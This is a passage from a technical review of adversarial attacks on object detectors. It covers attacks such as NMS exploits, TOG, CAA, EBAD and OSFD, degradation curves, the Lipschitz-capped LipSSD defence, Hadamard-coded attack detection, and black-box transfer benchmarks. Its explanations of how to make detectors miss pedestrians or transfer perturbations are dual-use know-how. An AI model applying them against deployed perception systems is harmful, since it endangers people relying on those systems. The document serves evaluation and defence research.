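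Detection transformers that don't use NMS are not directly exposed to these attacks. For other detectors, an evaluator should report the number of boxes entering NMS and the time per image on named hardware. Limiting the number of boxes keeps running time down but can also remove correct boxes if false ones score higher.

### Misplaced boxes and types of error

ShiftAttack exploits NMS without adding boxes. According to Winter and colleagues, it finds candidate boxes that overlap an object poorly and raises their confidence until they replace the better-placed ones. Suppose a car has two candidates, one with an IoU of 0.87 and a confidence of 0.9, and the other with an IoU of 0.45 and a confidence of 0.6. If the attack raises the second candidate's confidence to 0.95, NMS keeps it and deletes the first as a duplicate. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the car then counts as missed and the remaining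 box as a false positive.

If the second candidate had an IoU of 0.57, only COCO mAP would fall. The new box would pass two of the ten COCO thresholds, whereas the old one passed eight, so doing this to every object could cut COCO mAP by three quarters. ShiftAttack is measured by its success rate, and Winter and colleagues list no mAP result for it, so its effect on either mAP score is unclear.

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, introduced a tool that sorts a detector's errors by type, which helps to show what an attack has done. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) describes its six categories as follows:

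| Error type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Classification | Well-placed box, wrong class |
| Localisation | Right class, badly placed box |
| Classification and localisation | Wrong class, badly placed box |
| Duplicate | Correct box on an object that a higher-scoring box has already claimed |
| Background | Box that does not overlap any real object |
| Missed | Undetected object not explained by the first three types |

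A mislabelling attack should add mainly classification errors, a vanishing attack mainly missed objects, and a fabrication attack mainly background errors. Daedalus leaves near-copies in the output, but they are so small that few would count as duplicates, and most would probably count as localisation or background errors.

TIDE's error categories describe the detector's output and do not always identify the cause of an error. *What's in the Black Box?* found that TIDE's localisation errors come mainly from failures in the part of the detector that classifies boxes. Under ShiftAttack, for example, the detector still produces a well-placed box but gives a badly placed one a higher score. An evaluator who saw only the localisation errors might wrongly conclude that the attack had changed the box coordinates.

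### Averages over classes and sizes

mAP gives every class the same weight, so it can hide the loss of the class that matters most. If an attack on a COCO detector reduces the AP for "person" from 60 to zero and leaves the other 79 classes alone, mAP falls by 0.75 points. That is less than the difference between the two smoothing rules in the car example. For a driving system, it would mean losing every pedestrian. Attackers can aim for this directly, since Daedalus, for example, can be restricted to chosen classes such as "person".

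APloc and CSR have the opposite problem because they give every object the same weight. In a test set of 1,000 correctly detected objects, including 300 people and 10 bicycles, CSR falls by 30 points if an attack hides every person but by only 1 point if it hides every bicycle. Either kind of average can stay high when the detector misses a rare but important class, so an evaluator should publish the AP and recall of each safety-relevant class separately.

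AP also combines objects of all sizes within a class. Suppose a detector finds all 100 pedestrians in a test set with no false boxes, and an attack then makes it miss the 10 who appear largest. The AP for "person" falls from 100 to 90, and mAP over 80 classes falls by 0.125 points. The scores would be the same if the attack made it miss the 10 who appear smallest instead. But the pedestrians who appear largest are usually the closest to the camera, so a car has the least time to avoid them.

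*Underwater Object Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a tool called Diagnosis that separates results by object size and by the ratio of width to height. For each measure, it sorts the objects of each class into five groups, from the smallest 10 percent to the largest 10 percent. In the pedestrian example, recall would fall to zero in the group of largest objects and stay at 100 percent in the other four.

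## What measured degradation curves show

Many attack studies report mAP at a single budget, which doesn't show how quickly it falls as the budget grows. A few test the same detectors at several budgets. Lébé and colleagues provide the most detailed example, and they designed LipSSD to make this decline less steep.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

LipSSD is an SSD with a limited Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can amplify a change in its input. A network g has a constant of at most K if, for every image x and perturbation δ,

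‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K × ‖δ‖₂

With K = 1, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3 can change the network's output scores by at most 3 in total, no matter how the attacker computes the perturbation.

Suppose the "car" score for one box is 3 higher than the "truck" score. The smallest output change that makes them equal lowers one by 1.5 and raises the other by 1.5, which has a norm of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1. If the detector's Lipschitz constant K is 1, no perturbation with a norm below 2.1 can change the label. If K is 10, a norm of 0.21 might be enough. A lower cap on K should therefore delay the fall in mAP, provided the gaps between scores stay as wide. Dividing every score by ten would divide K by ten, but it would also shrink the gaps by the same factor, so the detector would be just as easy to fool.

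The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of more than 3,000. Lébé and colleagues rebuilt SSD's convolutional layers so that each has a constant of 1, which keeps their product at 1. They used nearly orthogonal weights, which keep most changes at their original size, because a layer that only avoids amplifying changes can still shrink them, and the training gradient would then fade as it passed back through the network. One pooling layer from the original SSD remains, and its constant of 3 triples the overall bound.

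The cap covers the class scores but not the final layers that predict the boxes, because it is unclear how well capped networks can learn to predict quantities such as box offsets. Confidence thresholds and NMS are unchanged and can still remove a box abruptly. The cap therefore does not guarantee any particular mAP, and the evidence that LipSSD is robust comes from running attacks on it.

Lébé and colleagues also tested SLipSSD, a variant with a looser cap. It multiplies each convolutional layer's output by a factor that depends on the ratio of the layer's outputs to its inputs. This raises the Lipschitz constant and improves clean accuracy.

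A second control is the temperature τ in the classification loss:

loss = (1/τ) × cross-entropy(τ × scores, true class)

With two classes and a gap of 0.5 between their scores, the true class gets a probability of 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 10. At the higher temperature, training does little to widen the gap further. A low temperature leads to wider gaps, which makes the detector more robust but less accurate on clean images. The temperature applies only to the classification loss, yet it also changed SLipSSD's robustness to attacks on the localisation loss. Lébé and colleagues suggest that it changes the features learned by the backbone, which the detector uses for both classification and localisation.

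### LipSSD on KITTI

The KITTI experiments used about 5,000 training images and 2,000 test images, resized to 1024 by 1024 pixels, with three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian). Under PGD on the localisation loss, the standard SSD's mAP@50 fell from 79.8 to 27.5 at an L2 budget of 1 and to 7.0 at a budget of 3. LipSSD's mAP@50 fell from 76.8 to 70.4 and 48.9 at the same budgets. At the larger budget, LipSSD kept 64 percent of its clean score, compared with 9 percent for the standard SSD.

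These budgets are small for images of this size. An L2 norm of 1 is a root-mean-square change of 0.14 brightness levels, and at that budget the standard SSD lost almost two thirds of its mAP@50. An L∞ budget of 8 levels allows an L2 norm about 18 times the larger of the two budgets, so the KITTI curves do not show how LipSSD would perform at the budgets common in other studies.

The TOG attacks gave the following mAP@50 scores.

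| Model | Clean | Fabrication, ε = 1 | Fabrication, ε = 3 | Vanishing, ε = 1 | Vanishing, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 79.8 | 21.1 | 5.7 | 32.7 | 1.6 |
| SLipSSD | 80.0 | 66.5 | 25.0 | 76.3 | 43.2 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 | 74.0 | 46.3 | 75.9 | 64.9 |

SLipSSD's mAP starts slightly above LipSSD's and ends about 21 points below it under both attacks. Linear interpolation between the measured points places the crossing at a budget of about ε = 0.3 for fabrication and just above ε = 1 for vanishing. At ε = 1, an evaluator would therefore choose SLipSSD after running only the vanishing attack, but LipSSD after running only the fabrication attack.

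The ranking of attacks can also change with the budget. Against the standard SSD, fabrication lowered mAP more at a budget of 1, and vanishing lowered it more at a budget of 3. A sweep that uses only the strongest attack at one of these budgets would therefore miss the lowest score at the other.

In Lébé and colleagues' fabrication attack, the perturbations that created false cars for the standard SSD looked mostly like unstructured noise, while those that succeeded against LipSSD concentrated around car-like structures in the image. This is only a visual comparison of some examples, but it suggests that fooling LipSSD takes a change that looks more like the object.

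### The cost in clean accuracy on Pascal VOC

On Pascal VOC, the cap reduced clean accuracy much more. Lébé and colleagues trained on about 16,000 images and tested on the 4,952 images in the 2007 test set, at 300 by 300 pixels. The table gives mAP@50 at an L2 budget of 3, which is a root-mean-square change of about 1.5 levels on these smaller images.

| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
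| None (clean) | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| PGD, classification loss | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| PGD, localisation loss | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| TOG fabrication | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| TOG vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| TOG mislabelling | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

On Pascal VOC, LipSSD's clean score is 22 points below SSD's, compared with 3 points on KITTI. Lébé and colleagues suggest that robustness is harder to achieve on a dataset like Pascal VOC. Part of the gap may also come from missing pretraining rather than the cap itself, because LipSSD's orthogonal layers cannot start from the existing pretrained weights that SSD models normally use. Training LipSSD takes about twice as long, although the finished detector runs at normal speed.

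Every attack reduced the standard SSD to less than 3 points, so its scores barely show which attack is strongest. LipSSD kept between 16.6 and 52.0 points under the same attacks. The classification attack did the most damage, even though it goes through the capped part of the network. Leaving the box layers uncapped was therefore not LipSSD's main weakness on this dataset. LipSSD kept 92 percent of its clean score under mislabelling but only 29 percent under the classification attack, so testing with a single attack can greatly overstate a detector's robustness.

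The cap can be combined with adversarial training. Lébé and colleagues trained both the standard SSD and SLipSSD on perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1, using Zhang and Wang's method, and then attacked them with a budget of 5. The table gives mAP@50.

| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | SSD, adversarially trained | SLipSSD, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 78.7 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 61.2 |
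| PGD, classification loss | 0.8 | 2.7 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| PGD, localisation loss | 1.7 | 7.2 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| TOG fabrication | 0.7 | 8.3 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| TOG vanishing | 0.9 | 7.3 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| TOG mislabelling | 0.5 | 13.6 | 38.4 | 53.7 |

The combination outperformed adversarial training alone by up to 15 points on the four attacks not used in training, but did slightly worse on the two that were. Lébé and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other and that the cap helps against unfamiliar attacks.

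But an attacker can choose the most effective method. The adversarially trained SSD's lowest score in the table is 15.1, and the combination's is 13.2, so by this measure the cap didn't help. SLipSSD without adversarial training did much worse than the adversarially trained SSD on every attack, despite a similar clean score. The more tightly capped LipSSD might have done better than SLipSSD, but the comparison at ε = 5 doesn't include it.

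### Other data and another detector

The same budget can have very different effects on different datasets. Lébé and colleagues also tested SSD and LipSSD on the runway images in LARD, and built LipFCOS, a capped version of FCOS. The table gives mAP@50 at an L2 budget of 1. The SSD models used images of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

| Dataset and model | Clean | PGD, classification loss | PGD, localisation loss | TOG fabrication | TOG vanishing |
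|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, FCOS | 78.7 | 35.1 | 36.9 | 44.1 | 57.5 |
| KITTI, LipFCOS | 74.7 | 69.0 | 70.7 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| LARD, SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| LARD, LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| LARD, FCOS | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| LARD, LipFCOS | 88.8 | 67.1 | 37.4 | 87.7 | 82.4 |

The standard SSD scored 15 points higher on clean LARD images than on clean KITTI images, but the localisation attack reduced its score to 1.6 on LARD and 27.5 on KITTI. A high clean score is therefore a poor predictor of how quickly a detector will fail.

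Object size may be part of the reason. Most LARD images contain one very small runway, and small objects leave less room for error in the boxes. A box 20 pixels wide falls below an IoU of 0.5 after a sideways shift of 7 pixels, whereas a box 100 pixels wide has to shift by 34. Small runways could also help explain why the localisation attack did far more damage to LipFCOS on LARD than the classification attack, as could the uncapped final layers that predict its boxes and centre-ness.

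### Sixty-one detectors at one budget

LipSSD and LipFCOS are modified versions of older detectors. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers a much wider range, with 61 detectors, but it measures reliability at only one L∞ budget, 8/255, using the lower of the mAP scores under BIM and PGD. This gives one point on each detector's curve, which allows comparisons between models but does not show where their mAP started to fall.

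On COCO, detectors with higher clean mAP tended to have higher attacked mAP, but the relationship was weak. Detectors have become more accurate over the years, but their robustness has not improved at the same rate. Exceptions include the detection transformers DINO and DDQ-DETR and the one-stage convolutional detector RTMDet, which combined high clean mAP with relatively good attacked mAP, but only with large backbones such as Swin-L or ResNeXt-101.

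The backbone's importance fits Lébé and colleagues' finding that the temperature in one loss also affected robustness to attacks on the other loss. In both cases, much of the detector's robustness seems to depend on the features that all its predictions share. However, the benchmark's comparison does not isolate the effect of backbone size, because Swin-L and ResNeXt-101 also differ in design.

DINO's strong result depends on the attack used. At the same budget, the attention attack by Jayasundara and colleagues left the Swin-L version with almost no mAP. Part of DINO's apparent robustness in the benchmark may therefore come from generic attacks that work poorly on it.

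A large budget can also hide a relationship between clean and attacked accuracy. Suppose four detectors score 30, 40, 50 and 60 on clean images, and 10, 15, 20 and 25 under attack at a small budget. At a larger budget they might all score between 0 and 1. Their order would then depend on tiny differences, and the relationship would appear weak or disappear.

The benchmark's segmentation results show this floor effect. Almost all the segmentation models failed at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Attacks with an L2 limit left more of their accuracy intact, and under those attacks, models with higher clean scores were clearly more robust. The weak relationship between clean score and robustness in detectors could have a similar cause, at least partly, and testing them at smaller budgets would help settle this.

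### Attacks compared with random noise

In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) tested Faster R-CNN at seven attack budgets, including small ones. The budgets ranged from 0.25 to 16, presumably in brightness levels. At each budget they ran TOG's untargeted, vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks, using ten steps that were each a quarter of the budget. They also added Gaussian noise, which changes all pixel values by random amounts, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels black or white.

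Strength here means the root-mean-square pixel change, so attacks and noise of the same strength are comparable. Gaussian noise has exactly the stated strength before clipping. A PGD-style attack that limits every change to ε normally falls slightly below it, because some pixels do not reach the limit. The noise should therefore be at least as large as the attack's perturbation, which makes it a fair control.

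On Pascal VOC, all four attacks lowered COCO mAP by similar amounts at each strength. They lowered it substantially even at strengths of 2 and below, and from 4 upwards almost nothing remained of the clean score of 40.4. Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise did not lower mAP at strengths of 2 or less, but both did at 4 and above, where salt-and-pepper noise lowered it more. The amount of change alone could therefore explain a small part of the attacks' effect at the larger strengths, while at 2 and below the effect is due entirely to the pattern of the change.

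On the driving dataset BDD100K, mAP also fell steadily from a clean score of 32.3 as the attacks grew stronger. Fabrication did slightly less damage than the other three attacks. Noise had no effect up to a strength of 4 and a slight effect above that.

These curves come from a modified Faster R-CNN with Hadamard-coded outputs. The network predicts a string of bits for each object instead of one score per class, and each class has its own codeword. With four classes, the codewords could be 1111 for "car", 1010 for "person", 1100 for "bicycle" and 1001 for "dog". Any two differ in exactly half of their bits. If the network outputs 1000, the second bit rules out car and bicycle, the third rules out car and person, and the fourth rules out car and dog. No class is left, so the bits contradict each other.

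Görnhardt and colleagues use the size of such contradictions to detect attacks. Their best method for object detection compares the size of a contradiction with the size expected for clean detections of similar confidence. The coded outputs reduce accuracy only slightly. For comparison, a standard Faster R-CNN scored 41.0 on VOC and 32.8 on BDD100K. The published curves cover only the coded version, so they do not show whether the codes also slow the fall in mAP.

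Görnhardt and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the method separates attacked images from clean ones. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. On BDD100K, the area was between 50 and 55 percent for all four attacks at a strength of 0.25. At a strength of 16, it was above 97 percent for three of them but only 70 percent for the vanishing attack. The method therefore works best at budgets where the detector has already lost most of its accuracy.

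Vanishing attacks are harder to catch because they make the detector more confident that the objects are background, which leaves few contradictions for the method to find. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of clean VOC images, the method flagged 1.7 percent of images under vanishing attacks, averaged over all strengths, compared with the 5 percent that random flagging would have caught.

None of the attacks tried to evade the check. The decoding step is differentiable, so an attacker who knew about the check could add the warning score to the attack's loss and lower both the score and the detector's accuracy. The check's detection rates against such an attacker could be much lower.

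### The shape the curves share

The measured curves seem to be parts of one shape that falls slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens near zero. The following table gives the average mAP@50 points lost per unit of L2 budget in two successive intervals, calculated from Lébé and colleagues' results.

| Model, dataset and attack | First interval | Loss per unit | Second interval | Loss per unit |
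|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, KITTI, localisation loss | 0 to 1 | 52.3 | 1 to 3 | 10.3 |
| LipSSD, KITTI, localisation loss | 0 to 1 | 6.4 | 1 to 3 | 10.8 |
| SLipSSD, KITTI, TOG vanishing | 0 to 1 | 3.7 | 1 to 3 | 16.6 |
| SLipSSD, VOC, TOG vanishing | 0 to 3 | 15.2 | 3 to 5 | 6.1 |
| SLipSSD, VOC, TOG mislabelling | 0 to 3 | 8.4 | 3 to 5 | 13.2 |

The standard SSD lost most of its accuracy in the first interval, so any shallow start to its curve lies below a budget of 1. On KITTI, LipSSD and SLipSSD lost accuracy faster in the second interval, so their measurements include the shallow start but stop before the end of the fall. On VOC, SLipSSD was past the steepest part of its curve under the vanishing attack but still approaching it under the mislabelling attack.

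The way mAP is calculated helps explain the shape of the curve. A small drop in a correct box's score doesn't change mAP until a false box ranks above it or the score falls below the confidence threshold. At first, only the weakest detections are close enough to these limits to be lost. As the budget grows, the attack reaches the much larger group of detections with moderate scores, and mAP falls quickly. Eventually few correct detections remain, so the decline slows. A capped network, or one with wider gaps between its scores, should have a longer shallow start, as the KITTI results show.

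Attack success rates can rise along a curve of the same shape. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on COCO that fabricate a chosen object. At a budget of 8 brightness levels, the success rate had almost reached its maximum on YOLOv5 but had barely begun to rise on Faster R-CNN.

A curve can also flatten well above zero because the attack has a narrow goal. Görnhardt and colleagues attacked a segmentation network on street scenes with a method that relabels only the pixels showing cars. At its most damaging, this attack left the network with 70.1 percent of its clean mIoU, while PGD left it with 2.7 percent. The attack was not meant to damage the other classes, so the high remaining score does not show that the network resisted it.

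In the same experiment, FGSM did more damage than PGD at strengths of 1 and 2, but PGD did more from 4 upwards. With enough steps and suitable settings, PGD should be at least as strong at every budget, because it can make any change that FGSM can. FGSM probably did better at low strengths partly because it moves every pixel to the edge of the budget, which works well when the budget is too small for the gradient to change much.

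Few comparable sweeps of mAP against a stated pixel budget seem to exist for recent versions of YOLO. Pham and colleagues' tests of YOLOv8 come closest, but they measure success rates against distortion and do not show how much mAP the models keep at small budgets.

The useful range of budgets depends on the detector. At an L2 budget of 1 on KITTI, FCOS lost more than half of its mAP@50 under the classification attack, but LipFCOS lost only 8 percent. A budget large enough to halve LipFCOS's clean score would probably reduce FCOS's to nearly zero. A budget can also be too small to be informative. The mislabelling attack left LipFCOS at its clean score of 74.7, which could mean that the detector is robust or that the attack isn't working, and only a test at a larger budget can show which.

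## Attacking a detector without access to its gradients

In the sweeps on LipSSD and the other detectors, the evaluator had the model's weights and could compute gradients. Someone attacking another organisation's system usually can't, but can use a transfer attack or a query attack. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a surrogate model. A query attack sends altered images to the target detector and uses its outputs to improve the perturbation.

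A pure transfer attack has only ε as its budget, because the attacker can take any number of steps on the surrogate without querying the victim. A query attack's budget also includes Q, the maximum number of images sent to the victim, so it has a separate curve of mAP against ε for each value of Q.

Researchers count queries differently. Nguyen and colleagues count one query each time an attack retrieves the victim's output to update the perturbation, and for white-box attacks they count every iteration. "Ten queries" in their results can therefore mean ten gradient steps or ten outputs from a detector whose gradients the attacker never sees.

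### Transfer between two copies of YOLOv3

Transfer can fail even when the surrogate and the victim have the same design. Winter and colleagues ran the TOG attacks on the YOLOv3 that comes with TOG's code and tested them on the YOLOv3 from MMDetection, a widely used detector library. The table gives mAP@50.

| Attack | TOG's YOLOv3 | MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 78.7 | 75.8 |
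| Untargeted | 1.9 | 59.5 |
| Vanishing | 17.2 | 66.9 |
| Fabrication | 37.1 | 68.2 |
| Mislabelling, second-ranked | 20.5 | 70.2 |
| Mislabelling, last-ranked | 16.4 | 69.7 |

The untargeted attack transferred best, but it lowered the score of MMDetection's YOLOv3 by only 22 percent. None of the other attacks lowered that model's score by more than 12 percent.

The change of model may not explain the whole gap. Chow and colleagues reported scores below 1 for the vanishing and fabrication attacks on their own YOLOv3, far lower than the 17.2 and 37.1 in the new tests. Something else in those tests, such as resizing the attacked images, may also have weakened the perturbations. Winter and colleagues left TOG out of their main benchmark because it transfers poorly.

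### CAA and its helper objects

One way to make a perturbation less specific is to compute it on several surrogates at once. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, did this and added a second idea. Detectors take the whole scene into account, so a false label should be easier to produce if the other objects fit it. Their mislabelling attack, CAA, works as follows:

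1. Count how often each pair of classes appears together in a set of ordinary photographs.
2. Pick one object in the image and a false label for it, say "table" for a bird.
3. Compute a perturbation that produces this label on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together, by lowering a weighted sum of their losses.
4. Send the image to the victim and stop if it reports a table there.
5. Otherwise, add a helper object that often appears with tables and compute a new perturbation. The attack might relabel a second bird as a chair or insert a false chair.

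CAA adds up to five helpers, one at a time, and makes up to six queries. It uses the victim model's outputs only to decide when to stop, so it is still mainly a transfer attack.

Cai and colleagues tested it on 500 images from VOC and 500 from COCO, each with two to six objects. An attack succeeded if the victim gave the false label to a box whose IoU with the chosen object was above 0.3. The table gives the success rate on VOC in percent, averaged over the six detectors that were not surrogates.

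| L∞ budget in levels | No helpers | Random helpers | Helpers that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.6 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| 20 | 28.9 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| 30 | 34.5 | 45.8 | 51.0 |

Most of the improvement came from having helpers at all, even with random labels and positions. At 10 levels, random helpers added about 9 points, and well-chosen ones added only 2.5 more. The attacks with helpers also try each image repeatedly until an attempt works, which alone should raise their success rate.

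*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) describes attacks that make no queries to the target detector. The target also checks whether the detected objects plausibly belong together, so an attack succeeds only if it produces the false label and passes this check. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the attacker estimates in advance which label changes are most likely to work, then makes a single attempt.

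### EBAD and the weights of the surrogates

When an attacker adds up the losses of several detectors, the largest loss can dominate the sum. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) found that YOLOv3's loss for a false label was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. With equal weights on the two losses and a budget of 10 levels, the attack succeeded 91.5 percent of the time on YOLOv3 but only 27.9 percent on Faster R-CNN, although it had the gradients of both.

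Their attack, EBAD, first balances the N surrogates by giving surrogate i the weight

αᵢ = (L₁ + … + L_N) / (N × Lᵢ)

where Lᵢ is its loss on the image at hand. If the losses are 60 and 1, the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, and each surrogate then contributes 30.5 to the total.

EBAD then tunes the weights for a particular victim. It computes a perturbation, sends the perturbed image to the victim and records the victim's loss for the false label. It raises or lowers one weight by a fixed amount, computes a new perturbation and keeps the value that gives the lowest victim loss, then moves to the next weight. EBAD therefore needs the victim's loss, whereas CAA needs only the victim's labels and boxes.

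The table gives the average success rate in percent on five unseen detectors, using 500 VOC images, two surrogates and at most five queries.

| Attack | 10 levels | 20 levels | 30 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9.8 | 17.1 | 19.1 |
| Tuned weights, no balancing | 24.2 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| Balanced weights, no tuning | 27.9 | 43.0 | 48.0 |
| EBAD (balanced and tuned) | 48.7 | 67.3 | 76.1 |
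| CAA | 27.2 | 43.2 | 49.4 |

With equal weights, raising ε beyond 20 levels barely helped because the attack wasted most of its budget on YOLOv3. An evaluator who saw only the equal-weights row might wrongly conclude that the victims were robust. Balancing the weights alone, without any feedback from the victim, did about as well as CAA.

The number of surrogates matters as much as the budget ε. On DETR at a budget of 10 levels, EBAD succeeded 10.6 percent of the time with one surrogate, 29.0 percent with two and 53.2 percent with five. Doubling the budget to 20 levels with two surrogates raised success to 48.0 percent, slightly less than adding three surrogates did. Extra queries helped less. The first two brought the largest gains, and success improved little more as the number approached ten.

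### OSFD and shared features

CAA and EBAD both target the detectors' outputs, which vary a lot between designs. OSFD (object-aware significant feature distortion) targets the internal features instead. Detectors with very different output layers often have similar backbones and train on the same images, so an attack on features is more likely to transfer to another detector.

As Winter and colleagues describe it, OSFD suppresses the features that matter most for an object and amplifies the ones around them, which causes false detections. It also varies the image while computing the perturbation, which should keep the perturbation from depending too closely on one input. The attacker does not choose the type of error and makes no queries. The parameter k controls the amplification. On an undefended YOLOv3, OSFD reduced mAP@50 from 75.8 to 20.2 at k = 1, 8.1 at k = 2 and 6.6 at k = 3, the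 default.

An earlier attack, RAD, also targets something that detectors share, the relevance maps that show how much each part of the image contributes to a detection. According to Nguyen and colleagues, RAD used a larger budget of 16 levels and required knowledge of the victim's architecture.

### Searching with queries alone

An attacker without a surrogate could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and watching the detector's scores. A single gradient for a 300 by 300 colour image takes about 270,000 queries. Random search needs fewer queries. The attacker changes a region of the image and keeps the change only if it makes the detections worse.

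PRFA (parallel rectangle flip attack) searches in this way, changing several rectangles at once. Winter and colleagues explain that it places them at critical points around the objects to stop the detector from simply finding a slightly worse box nearby. PRFA is designed to lower both the confidence scores and the IoU between the predicted and real boxes. Nguyen and colleagues note that the attacker must know the victim's architecture, so the attack is not fully black-box, even though it relies on queries.

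GARSDC uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a group of candidate perturbations and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. It searches for perturbations that both remove correct boxes and add false ones.

Nguyen and colleagues report that several studies of query-based attacks allowed between 5,000 and 100,000 queries per image, which they consider impractical. At 5,000 queries per image, the VOC 2007 test set would need almost 25 million queries for one value of ε. A victim detector that processes 40 images per second would take about a week to process them. EBAD with five queries per image needs about 25,000 queries in total.

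Authors often report the average number of queries as well as mAP, as the PRFA study did. This average is hard to interpret if it excludes images on which the attack failed, because those would have used the whole query budget.

### Seven detectors in one benchmark

Winter and colleagues compared four attacks under the same conditions, using seven detectors trained on COCO and the VOC 2007 test set. They ran each attack with its default settings and also tried other values of ε for CAA and EBAD. CAA and EBAD used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates. They made separate versions of OSFD from YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and a Mask R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone.

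EBAD sent its queries to one of its own surrogates, so its scores on the other detectors measure transfer without feedback from those detectors. The table uses the version that queried YOLOv3. It shows the relative drop in mAP@50 in percent. An asterisk marks results where the attack had access to the detector's gradients.

| Detector and backbone | Clean mAP@50 | CAA, ε = 10 | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
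|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 83.8* | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 17.7 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 89.0* | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 23.9 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 5.6 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* |
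| YOLOX, CSPNet | 87.5 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

OSFD transferred far better than the other attacks. With YOLOv3 as its surrogate, it did almost as much damage to Faster R-CNN and DETR as to YOLOv3 itself. CAA and EBAD aim only to change labels, but they still removed at least 72 percent of the score on their own surrogates, so their weak results on YOLOX and DINO are mostly a failure to transfer.

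The best surrogate for OSFD depended on the victim's backbone. Faster R-CNN was the best surrogate for attacking FCOS and DETR, which also have ResNet-50 backbones, while Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone was best for DINO.

CAA's two settings allow only a rough comparison of attack budgets, because ε is its step size. Raising ε from 10 to 30 about doubled the average L2 norm of the perturbation. DETR fell from 80.3 to about 61 at the lower setting and about 36 at the higher one, relative drops of 23.9 and 54.7 percent. DINO fell from 89.6 to about 89 and then about 86, drops of only 0.7 and 3.8 percent. DINO may still be in the range where its score falls slowly, so we can't tell from these two settings how it would respond to a stronger transfer attack.

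Computing the perturbations is slow. On one graphics card, EBAD took 17 seconds per image (about one day for the whole test set), OSFD took 44 seconds (about two and a half days) and CAA took 84 seconds (nearly five days).

Winter and colleagues also published APloc and CSR results, but the rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical in every column, including the clean scores. This must be an error, because the two detectors' mAP@50 scores differ. The duplicated values fit FCOS better. For example, OSFD computed on Mask R-CNN lowered that model's mAP@50 by 99.4 percent, but the duplicated row shows a drop of only 87.1 percent in APloc. Readers should not use either row until the error is corrected.

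### A wider test on COCO

Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD on COCO with an L∞ limit of 10 levels and at most 10 queries. In one experiment, they used each of seven detectors as the only surrogate and tested all 49 pairs of surrogate and victim on 500 images. A version of YOLOv3 with a small MobileNet backbone lost 43.4 percent of its mAP when EBAD had its gradients, the most of the seven. When the perturbations came from other models, it lost only 4.4 percent on average, the least of the seven. They concluded that robustness to white-box attacks is not correlated with robustness to black-box attacks.

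The results for DETR are less reliable. EBAD did slightly more damage with RetinaNet's gradients (8.8 percent) than with DETR's own (8.0 percent), a sign that the white-box attack had not converged.

A shared backbone did not guarantee transfer either. Perturbations generated on Faster R-CNN lowered RetinaNet's mAP by 19.1 percent but FCOS's by only 6.6 percent, although all three models use ResNet-50.

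In a larger experiment, Nguyen and colleagues computed perturbations on groups of surrogates, with RetinaNet as the queried victim, and tested them on more than 20 detectors using all 5,000 validation images. They also measured the effect of random noise with the same L∞ limit, a comparison missing from the benchmark by Winter and colleagues. The table gives the relative drop in mAP@50, in percent, for some of the unseen detectors. The group of two surrogates consisted of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and the group of four added FCOS and SSD.

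| Victim | Random noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates | YOLOv3 and GLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 12.2 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| RTMDet-X | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
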